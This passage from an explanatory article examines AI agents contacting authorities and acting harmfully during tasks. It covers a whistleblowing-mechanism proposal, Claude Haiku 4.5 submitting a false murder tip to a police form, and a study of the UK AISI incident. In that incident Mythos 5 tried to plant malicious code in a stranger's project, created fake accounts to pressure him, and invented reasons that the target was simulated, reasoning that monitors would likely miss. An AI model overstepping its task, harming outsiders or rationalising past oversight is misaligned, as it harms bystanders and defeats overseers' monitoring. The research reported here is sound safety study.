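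If a report passes, the system replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym and opens an investigation. A disclosure that breaks secrecy through a reporting channel but fails one of the other conditions can lead to a sanction.

The fourth condition is weak because it requires only that nothing reliable contradicts the claim, not that evidence supports it. An agent could meet it with a well-constructed guess, which investigators would have to catch later. The definition also doesn't provide for a compliance office that ignores the agent's first report. Whoever manages the case is supposed to pass it on, but may not do so in a firm that destroys evidence.

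Another gap is that the rule for unauthorised disclosures covers only channels intended for reporting. An email to a newspaper from an ordinary account might therefore fall outside both categories, although the proposal aims to prevent this kind of improvised disclosure. Slavkovik and colleagues call their mechanism a sketch that needs much more legal and technical work. One open legal question is whether the European Union's whistleblower protections would cover an engineer who builds a machine to do the reporting.

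Anthropic and other researchers have seen models try to contact the police in research tests, according to a commentary from the publisher O'Reilly on the testing of Claude 4. The writer knew of no such attempts in ordinary use.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, a message from Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a police website, but the model wasn't trying to report a crime. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that its task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips.

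The model filled in the form as if it were a witness, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

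The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". In a statement quoted by the Associated Press, they said that unsolved cases involve grieving families and that companies must take steps to keep their systems from submitting false information.

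This wasn't whistleblowing, because the model had no evidence or privileged information, and nothing suggests that it had judged anyone's conduct. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude seems to have been "producing example content for the task" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. That explanation fits the task, but an investigator who believed the tip would have been misled either way.

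According to Bot Mutiny, the model's instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details and making destructive submissions, but didn't forbid submitting forms. Someone who understood what a murder tip line is for would not need that rule, because a false tip can waste an investigator's time or point to an innocent person. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of all the cases to date as minimal.

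The case shows that a model can trigger enforcement if it has access to a form and a task that makes filling in the form look like progress. It doesn't need to recognise a violation or have punishment as a goal. An agent's contact with the police is therefore no better evidence of a moral judgement than a chatbot's mention of the police.

### Condemning an attack and continuing it

Another incident that July let researchers compare a model's verdict with its conduct in the same situation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had given Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people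 and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project belonging to someone unconnected with the exercise. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. The model called its targets "personas" in its reasoning, so it may have attacked the maintainer only because it mistook a real person for a character in the exercise.

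Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the incident with no connection to the internet:

1. They stopped the original run just before the model submitted the malicious code, and took the summary of its progress that lets a model carry on with a long task.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
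3. In some copies the model carried on with the task, while another model simulated the results of its actions.
4. In other copies they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

It took about four of the additions for Mythos 5 to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs.

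A direct prohibition worked much better. When the summary also included a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Even so, Mythos 5 usually obeyed an instruction to stop, while facts that gave it the same reason to stop had no visible effect.

Other models also condemned the attack and continued it. Järviniemi and colleagues found this gap between judgement and action in six of the seven models they compared, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. The size of the gap depended on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, without mentioning harm, the gap was clear just in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A question about harming a real person may prompt a cautious answer. If so, some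 of the other models' verdicts were less firm than they seemed.

Anthropic found similar behaviour when it replayed a separate incident and made it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also notes that in some cases the models tried to stop the task.

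### Reasons that let the task continue

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by arguing that the maintainer wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted them in the models' answers. The most common was based on a file in the project that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this file as a sign that the target was staged, but many human programmers use such assistants.

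Mythos 5 also reasoned that a responsible exercise would never send it to attack a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. The premise shows that the model could recognise that attacking strangers is wrong, but it used that knowledge to reach a convenient conclusion about who the maintainer was.

All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. As the task went on, it also became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded models for completing tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect,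 because they had little information about the training.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that, in some runs, the model may not have judged the attack until the researchers asked about it. Among the runs in which models continued the attack, their written reasoning mentioned real-world harm in only 11 to 57%, depending on the model. Asking the model for its verdict just before its next step, and leaving the answer in view, would show whether a stated verdict restrains it.

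The invalid reasons can also make violations harder to detect. Developers use other models to monitor agents, partly by reading the agents' reasoning. After one of its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

### How general is the gap?

A replay that begins in the middle of an attack can't measure how often a model would start one. By that point Mythos 5 had already chosen its target and prepared the code, and the summary presented this as work in progress. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment with short scenarios, pressure to do wrong widened the gap between acting and judging only slightly, if at all. The models and measures are too different for a direct comparison, but a long task with an attack already under way may be a much harder test than a single choice. If so, a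 model that acts correctly in a short scenario might still do wrong under pressure during a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to see whether the behaviour occurred more widely. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When it didn't, they classified the main reason found in its reasoning.

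| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
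| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at 0% had different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, and GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. GPT-5.5 might therefore behave worse if the attack were easier or if the model were more capable. A count of violations doesn't show this difference in reasoning.

The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It may therefore have believed that nobody real was involved, although the attacks were still outside its instructions.

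Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also more likely to suspect that they were being tested on alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.
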